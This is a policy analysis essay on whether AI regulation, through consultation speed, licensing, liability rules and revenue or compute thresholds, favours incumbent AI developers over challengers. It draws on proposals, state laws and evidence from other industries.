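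Short consultations should hurt groups with few staff, even though a large company's relative advantage is the same in a long one. Suppose a company has ten people working on policy, an advocacy group has one person at half time, and a competent reply takes 20 days of work. In a two-week consultation, the company has 100 working days and the group has 5. In twelve weeks, the company has 600 and the group has 30. The ratio is twenty to one in both cases, but only the longer consultation gives the group time to reply properly. Once it has enough time, extra weeks help it little, and replying to each new draft of the rules takes another 20 days. The real imbalance is also large. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

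Haste can also replace published procedure with private bargaining. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. A startup that knows nobody in the White House would do badly in such negotiations. But being large did not protect Anthropic, on which the administration imposed the June restrictions, or OpenAI, which it pressed to limit a release. Discretion favours the developers the administration likes, who may not be the largest. Slow procedure can also lead to discretion. Dickinson describes agencies that found formal rulemaking so burdensome that they used guidance documents and informal enforcement instead.

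Finally, early rules can be hard to change. Dickinson warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs, because lawmakers have to guess where a technology is going. If a statute required exactly the tests that leading developers ran in 2026, a newcomer with a safer but unusual system might have to pay for tests that produced no useful information, while the incumbents kept running the tests they already used. Haste makes such a mistake more likely, but how long it lasts depends on how easily legislators or regulators can amend the rule.

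### Regulatory debt

In December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart developed this worry into an argument against quick fixes. Technical debt builds up when programmers take shortcuts to release a product on time, which makes each later feature harder to add. By analogy, regulatory debt builds up when a government regulates new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries, such as when it uses export controls to restrict an AI model.

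Ramzanali and Lenhart's main historical case is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended general principles for handling personal records, including that people be able to see and correct their own. Congress put the principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. It later passed narrow laws, one sector or scandal at a time, such as a 1988 law protecting video rental records after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Meanwhile the markets for data, cloud computing and online search, on which AI companies now depend, became highly concentrated. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing, encourage competition and protect data.

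They concede that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now and that any one approach may be better than nothing. So their dispute with Lehane, who says that no first step will be perfect, is about whether an imperfect first law makes a better second one more or less likely. Narrow privacy laws did not lead to a general one, but states have so far built on one another's AI laws. California and New York required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois then also required independent audits. A federal law that overrode state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have, could end that progress even if Congress took years to write it. A modest federal law that left state laws in place could pass quickly and leave room for improvement.

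### What incumbents gain from delay

The strongest reply to critics of haste is that delay can also benefit incumbents. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats regulatory capture and economic lock-in as reasons to regulate in advance, since dominant firms have more money for lobbying. The growth in lobbying spending fits this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported about $2.5 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and Transformer puts their combined total for a later year at $6 million. Legislators who postpone a decision may therefore face a stronger lobby later.

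Companies can also use a period without enforcement to make their practices accepted. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that officials had let technology companies break existing rules for as long as ten years, partly because enforcers did not understand what was happening. The example was racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. Each year made the lack of protection seem more normal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central regulator, but it also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to entry.

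A long process is also expensive to follow. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, but few volunteers can attend them all. But delay entrenches incumbents only if they pull ahead of challengers in the meantime. R Street reported in early 2025 that the lead was changing and prices were falling, which suggests that incumbents had not clearly pulled ahead by then.

The slow passage of the European Union's AI Act gave legislators time to add rules and industry time to lobby. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they could add some. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with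 industry. One expert recalled efforts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Large American companies were not the only ones to benefit from the long negotiation. Mistral, a French challenger, lobbied for an exemption with help from Cédric O, a former government official who had joined it.

Drafting the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet the Act's duties, took less than a year, from September 2024 to July 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. Birhane and colleagues say that the drafters, working with industry, weakened the text at every stage until protections for human rights became optional. This is consistent with haste helping incumbents, but companies had also pressed for weaker rules during the slower drafting of the Act.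 Making a duty optional also relieves incumbents without burdening challengers.

Legislators introduced and passed California's SB 53 in 2025, and its exemption for smaller companies suggests that a law passed quickly need not protect large developers from small ones. But much of the deliberation behind SB 53 took place before its introduction. Legislators had argued over SB 1047 for much of 2024, and Governor Newsom had then commissioned a report from outside experts.

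### Safeguards for fast rules

Metcalf reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. One is the regulatory market, in which government-licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. Amodei offers a version of it as one way to run his tests. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that such regulators could draw on practical knowledge that officials are slow to acquire. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be more likely to avoid capture than a single public one, though the paper neither models capture nor claims to solve it. But companies may prefer the most lenient regulator. To prevent that, the government would need to judge the regulators' work, which takes the expertise it lacks.

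An expiry date limits how long a hurried mistake can last, since legislators must vote again to keep the rule. It does not undo the damage if challengers quit or sell themselves to an incumbent in the meantime. The rule also lapses by default, so if the largest companies dislike it, they need only block its renewal, even if the danger is real.

Mandatory review avoids that problem by leaving the rule in force while someone examines it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* describes a 2013 proposal for an independent commission that would periodically assess rules the public submitted for review. The commission would then send Congress a package of repeals and improvements to accept or reject as a whole. To review an AI rule, it would need to know how many developers were entering and leaving the market before the rule took effect,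 and how far challengers trailed the leaders. Legislators in a hurry should therefore have those figures collected at the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

American agencies can sometimes adopt a rule before inviting public comment. This suits an emergency, but the comments arrive after companies have spent money on compliance. A company that has paid for a useless test may want to keep the requirement so that its next rival has to pay too. Agencies could reduce this problem by promising a final decision by a fixed date and by asking for evidence from firms that have stayed out of the market.

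Funding for public-interest groups deals most directly with the problem of short consultations. In the earlier example, a grant to employ two people full time would let the advocacy group complete its 20 days of work in two weeks, so the government could keep the short timetable. Wei and colleagues recommend funding that is independent of industry, along with more technical expertise in government and civil society. Independence matters because a group that hopes for a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI, for example, was reviewing candidates for grants after it invited responses to its policy ideas.

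Governments can also prepare before an emergency. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should establish the means of making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves. One of her examples is a registration system for frontier models. If developers already had to register their models, officials would know more about them before asking anyone for a briefing.

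Expiry dates and reviews would have done little about the June 2026 restrictions, because officials settled the terms in private. In such cases the government could at least publish its reasons and the conditions on which it lifted a restriction, so that developers without contacts in Washington could ask for the same treatment.

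## Licensing and approval before release

Riedl, Gans and Howard all objected to a licensing requirement, which Altman proposed in 2023. Some later proposals would not require a licence and would affect challengers differently.

### How a licence differs from other rules

A company that needs a licence has to wait until officials act. Registration is much lighter, because the company only has to tell the government that a model exists and can then go ahead. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish or report information, such as the results of its safety tests. An auditing rule requires it to let an outsider check its claims. Liability applies after a product has caused harm. The people harmed can sue for compensation, even if no regulator ever examined the product.

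Governments often combine testing and approval rules. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for this combination, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to new drugs. A company must test its product before releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Governments also often require testing without requiring approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but did not make release depend on official approval.

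Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto reinforce each other. A drug company follows the regulator's instructions about trials because it will later need its approval. It also has other drugs in development, so it wants a good reputation with the agency, which can improve its chance of approval and shorten the wait. This gives companies a reason to behave well, but it also adds to the advantage familiar applicants already have over newcomers.

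### What the main proposals contain

Howard was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. The options for compliance included requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, and giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations. Howard's argument about control of the licensing board therefore applies only to the version of the proposal that includes licensing.

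Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further in September 2023. Their framework had five pillars, including a licensing regime under an independent oversight body and legal accountability for harm, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* reports that the body could audit companies that applied for licences, and that private citizens could sue over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, and the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported licences for such models. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, but by 2026 many challengers could match it. A licensing requirement set at GPT-4's level would have come to cover far more companies than the senators had in mind.

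Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. It would apply only to the largest developers, who would test their models for the four dangers listed in Amodei's June essay. They would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and a system card describing the model's abilities and limits with each major release. They would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would have access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models and would publish a review.

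A government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, such as making it go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

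Anthropic's framework is milder than Amodei's accompanying essay suggests. He compares AI models to aircraft and wants them to pass technical tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration requires of aeroplanes. But an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate before its plane can carry passengers, whereas under the framework a developer could release its model if the agency overseeing AI did nothing. Companies in good standing would therefore not face the approval requirement Gans objected to in 2023. A company in violation would have to satisfy the agency before its next release, which is close to needing a licence.

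OpenAI had published a federal framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the framework's evaluator cannot block a deployment. Amodei moved further from OpenAI's position on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Infocom reports that he now wants government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release when capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. Because such a rule covers training, it can stop a company before it has anything to sell.

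| | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | One option | Yes | No, but power to block after listed violations |
| Registration | Yes | Yes | No separate register |
| Disclosure | Reports to regulators | Yes | System cards, risk reports and incident reports |
| Outside checks | External scrutiny of models | Audits by the oversight body | At least one independent evaluator |
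| Liability | Not a central part | New right to sue | Existing law continues, with no immunity |

Congress has adopted none of the three. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state legislation through June 2026, the states have passed mostly modest laws that match what the industry already does, and their most demanding bills have failed. Such laws cost the leading developers almost nothing, but a newcomer covered by them has to build from scratch the systems that those developers already have.

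### The fixed-cost argument

Suppose a rule costs each developer $20 million a year in tests, documents and legal work. All the figures in this example are hypothetical. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, and a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. In general, if the fixed cost is $F$, revenue is $s$, and there is also a charge $v$ on each dollar of revenue, the burden as a share of revenue is

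$$b(s) = \frac{F}{s} + v$$

The smaller company would still bear the heavier burden if a fee proportional to sales were added. A fee of 1 per cent would raise the burden to 1.04 per cent of sales for the large company and 21 per cent for the smaller one. Since the large company has 500 times the sales, it would bear the heavier burden only if it paid more than 500 times as much.

Delay can cost more than paperwork. Suppose approval takes three months, and the large company expected its new model to bring in an extra $400 million a month. If it never recovers those sales, it loses $1.2 billion, or 2.4 per cent of its annual revenue. The startup must keep spending $10 million a month on researchers and rented chips, which comes to $30 million, or 30 per cent of its annual revenue. Compliance costs bring the total to half its annual revenue. The large company can also keep selling its old model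 while it waits, whereas the startup may have nothing else to sell.

The result reverses if the regulator reserves long reviews for models that are more capable than anything already on the market. The large company still loses 2.4 per cent of its revenue. The startup, whose model is no more capable than what customers can already buy, takes a short standard test for $1 million, or 1 per cent, and has three months to catch up.

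Anthropic's framework only partly works like this. A developer must publish a new system card when a model is materially more capable than any covered model *that developer* has previously deployed. A covered challenger that was catching up quickly would therefore need new cards at least as often as the leader, even if its models added no danger beyond that of models already on the market. Comparing each model with the best on the market would burden challengers less, but it would also reduce scrutiny of a second company whose safeguards might be much worse than the first's.

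Revenue is a poor measure of what it takes to enter the frontier market, though, because a company needs a lot of money before it sells anything. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that training the most capable models costs a great deal while serving each extra customer costs very little. They expect this to push the market towards one or a few leading producers even without regulation. If training costs $1 billion, compliance at $20 million adds 2 per cent to the cost of entry, which would deter only a company already close to staying out.

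The risk of refusal could matter much more than the cost of compliance. If investors think the government has a one-in-ten chance of refusing to approve a $1 billion model, they need about $1.11 billion from an approved model to break even on average. The extra $111 million is more than five times the compliance cost. For a company whose last five models all passed, the chance of refusal might be one in a hundred, which adds only about $10 million. So the lawyers and paperwork that critics talk about are probably the smaller part of the problem. An open-ended power to refuse approval would hurt newcomers more than a demanding test with a clear pass mark and a deadline.

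Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and he fears that AI will produce new drugs faster than regulators can handle them. He proposes a much lighter process for AI models, but the same problem would arise if developers released models faster than evaluators could test them. Anthropic concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist. While evaluators are scarce, a startup could lose months waiting for one, and companies that already work with evaluators would have an advantage.

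### Evidence from other industries

The best recent evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, measuring traffic and similar jobs. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so vendor concentration rose by 17 per cent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

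By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, although an effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped after a month would therefore have found stronger evidence of entrenchment than one that covered the whole year.

The same research also suggests that large firms could gain from regulation for reasons that have little to do with compliance costs. Website owners chose which vendors to drop, and a nervous owner might trust Google more than a little-known company to obey the law. A bank choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way. If so, a safety rule could bring incumbents more customers even if it exempted their smaller rivals. A public certificate that small developers could also obtain might help them more than an exemption.

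In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on entry. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, and estimate that GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit and halved the entry of new apps in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of app entry and consumer choice, they calculated that consumers' long-run benefit from apps fell by about a third. Nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so the missing apps probably included some that many people would have used.

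These effects are large, but apps are often made by one person or a small team, and a modest legal bill can decide whether they release an app at all. The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small business that builds a product on someone else's model. Anthropic's framework would not apply to such businesses, but a law that put duties on every use of AI could affect them much as the GDPR affected app makers. For companies that train frontier models, the studies are much better evidence of the direction of a possible effect than of its size.

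The US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), Stigler's example of controlled entry, is an extreme American case of licensing as a barrier. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found in the 1970s that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled domestic airline service and granted none. Applicants had to show that the public needed their service, and existing airlines could oppose them in the proceedings.

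However, the FAA and its predecessors, not the CAB, licensed airlines for safety. When Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, it removed the economic barrier but kept the safety rules, and many new airlines then started flying. The two regimes suggest that a licence's effect on new entrants depends heavily on what an applicant must prove. None of the three AI proposals would make a developer prove that the market needs another model. If lawmakers added such a test, or let incumbents contest a rival's application, the CAB's record would become directly relevant.

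Amodei's comparison with the FAA isn't entirely reassuring either. An AI developer resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than an airline, and two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets. Certification can't be the whole explanation, because designing a jet would cost billions of dollars without it. Training a frontier model is also expensive, which will make it harder to isolate the effects of an AI licence.

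A legislature can make an approval regime easier to enter, as the US Congress did for drugs with the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Before the Act, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a modern drug often had to supply its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective. The Act let it show instead that its copy was bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same active ingredient into the body at the same rate and to the same extent. In return, makers of original drugs could obtain longer patents. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that generic drugs' share of prescriptions had risen from 19 per cent in 1984 to 43 per cent in 1996. States also contributed to the rise by making it easier for pharmacists to substitute generics.

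Congress did this without lowering the safety standard, by no longer making each newcomer pay to prove what regulators already knew. An AI regulator could likewise publish its tests, or let a startup that adapts an approved model test only what it changed. But a generic drug is a chemical copy, and nobody knows how to show that two separately trained language models are equally safe. The Act also did little for a company with a new drug. The challenger most likely to threaten an AI incumbent is one with a better model, and that model would have to go through the full process.

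### Objections to licensing AI

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, concluded that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are all harder to carry out than their supporters assume. To run a licensing system, a government would have to decide who needs a licence and what an applicant must show, but experts don't agree on the tests and few of them work for the government. They also warned that regulatory goals can conflict. For example, a licence meant to improve safety might reduce competition.

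Carpenter and Ezell show where the comparison between AI models and drugs fails. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and customers can adapt it further. Drug regulators also know many of the dangers to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how likely it is, whereas nobody has comparable statistics on loss of control over AI. The FDA knows when a company tests a new drug on people because the company must register the drug first, but an AI developer can train and test a model without anyone outside the company noticing.

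They don't conclude that governments should give up on approval, and they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to solve some of these problems. Drug regulation developed alongside the science of clinical trials, so a regulator need not start with perfect tests. Until the tests improve, it would make sense to attach only modest consequences to them. Anthropic allows for this when it suggests that policymakers begin with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice later. The objection applies more strongly to its chief executive's November proposal. Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard in *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that Amodei concedes the capability measures for blocking models are still in development. Desai said nobody can enforce such a threshold until those measures exist.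 He suspects that companies facing cheaper Chinese models want barriers they can define themselves.

Vague tests would give more power to whoever helps define them, but they can also be easy to pass. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a determined company would find it hard to game required risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. If every company can pass, the rule excludes few challengers, but it doesn't make anyone much safer.

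Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that approval regulation works only in an industry with a limited number of firms. A regulator can watch drug companies partly because there aren't too many of them. They admit they have no proof of this. If they are right, effective licensing partly depends on concentration and may also increase it, and an agency might come to prefer a market with few companies. Altman had made a similar point to the Senate when he named ease of supervision as an advantage of having few developers.

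Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licensing could work. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argued that training keeps getting cheaper, so many groups would soon be able to build models that only a few companies could build at the time. Stopping unlicensed models, they said, would require extraordinary surveillance. They also thought licensing would make AI less safe by concentrating it. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attack that works on one model can work on every product that uses it. They preferred to strengthen defences at the points where attackers would do harm.

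One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article on AI Snake Oil replied that a limit set at OpenAI's scale would not hinder small businesses because none of them would ever reach it. That is a fair answer to the claim about small firms, provided the limit rises as computing gets cheaper. But if a dangerous model also gets cheaper to train, a rising limit will eventually miss it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed. Such a threshold would cover the cheap dangerous model, but also some challengers that the original limit would have exempted.

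The argument about shared weaknesses is harder to answer, although licensing might not be their main cause. Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to be concentrated anyway. They think this could have a benefit, because competition can push companies to release products early and spend less on safety. A licence that kept out one more frontier developer would therefore reduce the variety of models, but it might make the remaining developers more cautious. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

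### Regulating uses instead

Howard's alternative was to regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a formal model in which this can benefit a large developer. A general-purpose developer first brings a product to safety level $\beta_0$. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the product for hospitals, then raises it to $\beta_1$, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version their profits are

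$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $U_G$ is the developer's profit, $U_D$ is the specialist's, $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, $\delta$ is the developer's share, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for each of them.

With invented values of $r=4$, $\delta=\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $c_0=c_1=1$, and without regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 1, the specialist raises it to 2, and each earns 3. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 1.8, the developer can spend nothing on safety because the specialist must do the work anyway. The final product is then less safe, at 1.8 instead of 2. The developer's profit rises to 3.6 and the specialist's falls to 0.36.

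This example fixes the division of revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. They still find that regulating specialists alone often leaves the developer better off. Suitable minimum standards for both companies can leave everyone in the model better off than no regulation would. The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show how regulation would affect rival developers. But it does show that a rule on uses can shift costs from a large company to the smaller ones that depend on it, which weakens the argument that such rules protect small companies.

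### Liability as an alternative

Critics of mandatory audits often prefer liability because it grows with the harm a company does. If lawsuits and insurance cost every developer 0.1 per cent of its sales, the $50 billion company in the earlier example would pay $50 million and the $100 million startup would pay $100,000. An audit might cost each of them $20 million, even if neither had harmed anyone. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict which tests will matter, because companies that may have to pay for harm have a reason to look for the dangers themselves.

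Liability also has fixed costs. A lawsuit that costs $5 million to defend would consume 5 per cent of the startup's revenue, even if the startup won. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers, and he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium risked replacing emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, also distrusts American liability law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he complains that juries and judges routinely find fault with products that expert regulators have judged safe, and that the system keeps many products from existing.

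The main objection to relying on liability is that it comes too late for a catastrophe. A court can make a company pay for a faulty medical chatbot, but it can't compensate people who have died in a pandemic, and it can't collect more than the company has. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, a company with $50 billion could pay at most 5 per cent, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the accident. A startup with $100 million could pay only 0.01 per cent. Liability is therefore weakest against small companies that build dangerous models. That may help them challenge larger developers, but it is a poor reason for the public to prefer liability.

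As a partial solution, Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the actual loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked causing more harm than it could pay for. This would give companies a reason to avoid catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happened. Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. But punitive damages only work if a smaller accident comes first, and an insurance requirement is itself a condition that newcomers must meet to do business.

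Some proposals would let companies accept safety oversight in exchange for less legal liability. Under Ball (2025), frontier developers could choose to be certified by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, announced a bill under which models that meet federal best practice in a category of risk would gain a safe harbour from state liability for that category. He hopes developers will compete on safety to earn this protection.

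Such trades could favour large companies more than either rule would by itself. Suppose a certificate costs $20 million and removes half of a company's liability costs in the earlier example. The large company saves $25 million and comes out $5 million ahead. The startup would save only $50,000, so it goes without the certificate and remains exposed to lawsuits. This gap arises because the value of the protection rises with sales while the cost of the certificate stays the same. A regulator could correct this by charging small developers much less for certification.

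Amodei rejected the trade in November 2026. In the passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He also thinks liability is not enough by itself and wants safety rules as well. Anthropic had taken the same position on immunity in June. A challenger large enough to fall under his rules would face both testing costs and the risk of lawsuits, so keeping liability doesn't make entry cheaper. But Anthropic is turning down a protection that would be worth most to the companies with the most sales, which is hard to explain if it aims to shelter incumbents.

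## Size thresholds and exemptions for smaller developers

Supporters of frontier safety laws answer the fixed-cost argument by saying that a duty can't burden a company it doesn't apply to. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that most startups would have "little or no new duties" under California's 2024 bill. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* said the bill would not apply at all to anyone who spent less than its limits. The law firm Akerman expects Illinois's 2026 law to apply to perhaps a dozen companies. If they are right, the direct cost falls on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their closest rivals, and the claim that such rules burden challengers more than incumbents looks weak.

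### Where the lines are

Most of the thresholds combine the computing used to train a model with the developer's revenue. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. President Biden's rescinded executive order used the same figure, and the European Union's threshold is ten times lower (DLA Piper, 2025). The three states reserve their main duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

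| Measure | Threshold for the main duties | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over $10^{26}$ operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations costing over $10 million | Before training, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries with each release, report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
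| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over $10^{25}$ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force since August 2025 |
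| Anthropic's framework | Over $10^{25}$ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Safety framework, risk reports, independent evaluation, security programme | Proposal |

SB 53 puts some duties on frontier developers below the revenue line. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. New York and Illinois have the same lighter set of reporting duties, so Akerman slightly overstates the exemption in Illinois when it says that every other company is exempt. But a small team could write the required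 report quickly, and in all three states the civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. A company therefore could not avoid them by moving to another state, and a foreign challenger has the same duties as an American one of the same size unless it gives up those users.

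### What the money test measures

SB 1047 would have imposed its duties before training began, according to the summary in *California's SB 1047 AI Safety Law Awaits Gov. Newsom Approval* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024). A challenger would have had to write its safety protocol before it had a product to sell. New York's original RAISE Act also measured spending, applying to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A revenue test burdens challengers less because the main duties begin only after a company has found customers.

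The state laws count all of a company's revenue, even if it has nothing to do with AI. A carmaker with $10 billion in sales that trained its first frontier model would face the full set of duties before it sold any AI. Anthropic's framework would exempt the carmaker until its AI revenue or research spending became large. The framework would cover a startup that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research but has no revenue, while the state laws would apply only the lighter duties to that startup.

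The spending test in Anthropic's proposal could therefore cover some of the company's best-funded challengers before they have any income. This makes sense for safety, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has no customers. The burden would also be moderate, since a $20 million compliance bill would add 2 per cent to a $1 billion research budget.

### The cost of crossing the line

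Suppose again that compliance costs $20 million a year, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $499 million pays nothing. A company just above the threshold pays 4 per cent of its revenue, while one with $2 billion pays 1 per cent and one with $50 billion pays 0.04 per cent. The exemption protects a challenger while it is small, but when it crosses the threshold, just as it is becoming a serious rival, it pays a hundred times the share of its revenue that the largest company does.

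The jump could discourage growth. If the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs another $100 million in revenue to recover the $20 million, so it would earn more by staying just below $500 million than by growing to anywhere between $500 million and $600 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about three months, so the jump is more likely to hold back a specialist in a limited market than a fast-growing rival to OpenAI.

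A company could also avoid the main duties by keeping its training runs below $10^{26}$ operations, whatever its revenue. That would do more to entrench incumbents, because a challenger would give up some capability while the leaders trained larger models. Its choice would depend on how much the extra computing is worth. If a larger model would bring in $200 million in additional profit, avoiding a $20 million compliance cost is not a good reason to train a smaller one.

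Growing companies get some warning because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in March doesn't become a large frontier developer until the following January. Illinois then allows another 90 days before its audit requirement begins. Legislators could make the change more gradual by requiring only the published framework in the first year and adding the audit later. If the cost of complying started at $5 million and rose in proportion to revenue, reaching $20 million at $2 billion, a company would pay 1 per cent of its revenue throughout that range.

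A startup that sold itself to an incumbent would still have these duties, because the laws count affiliates' revenue toward the size threshold. But the buyer would probably already have a safety framework and staff to maintain it, so the sale could save the startup much of the cost of complying alone. Gans's worry that licensing would push successful startups to sell themselves therefore applies, though less strongly, to a duty that begins at a fixed size.

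Fees and fines could also be harder on new entrants. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar provision. If the regulator cost $12 million a year and twelve companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. Shares proportional to revenue would remove this difference.

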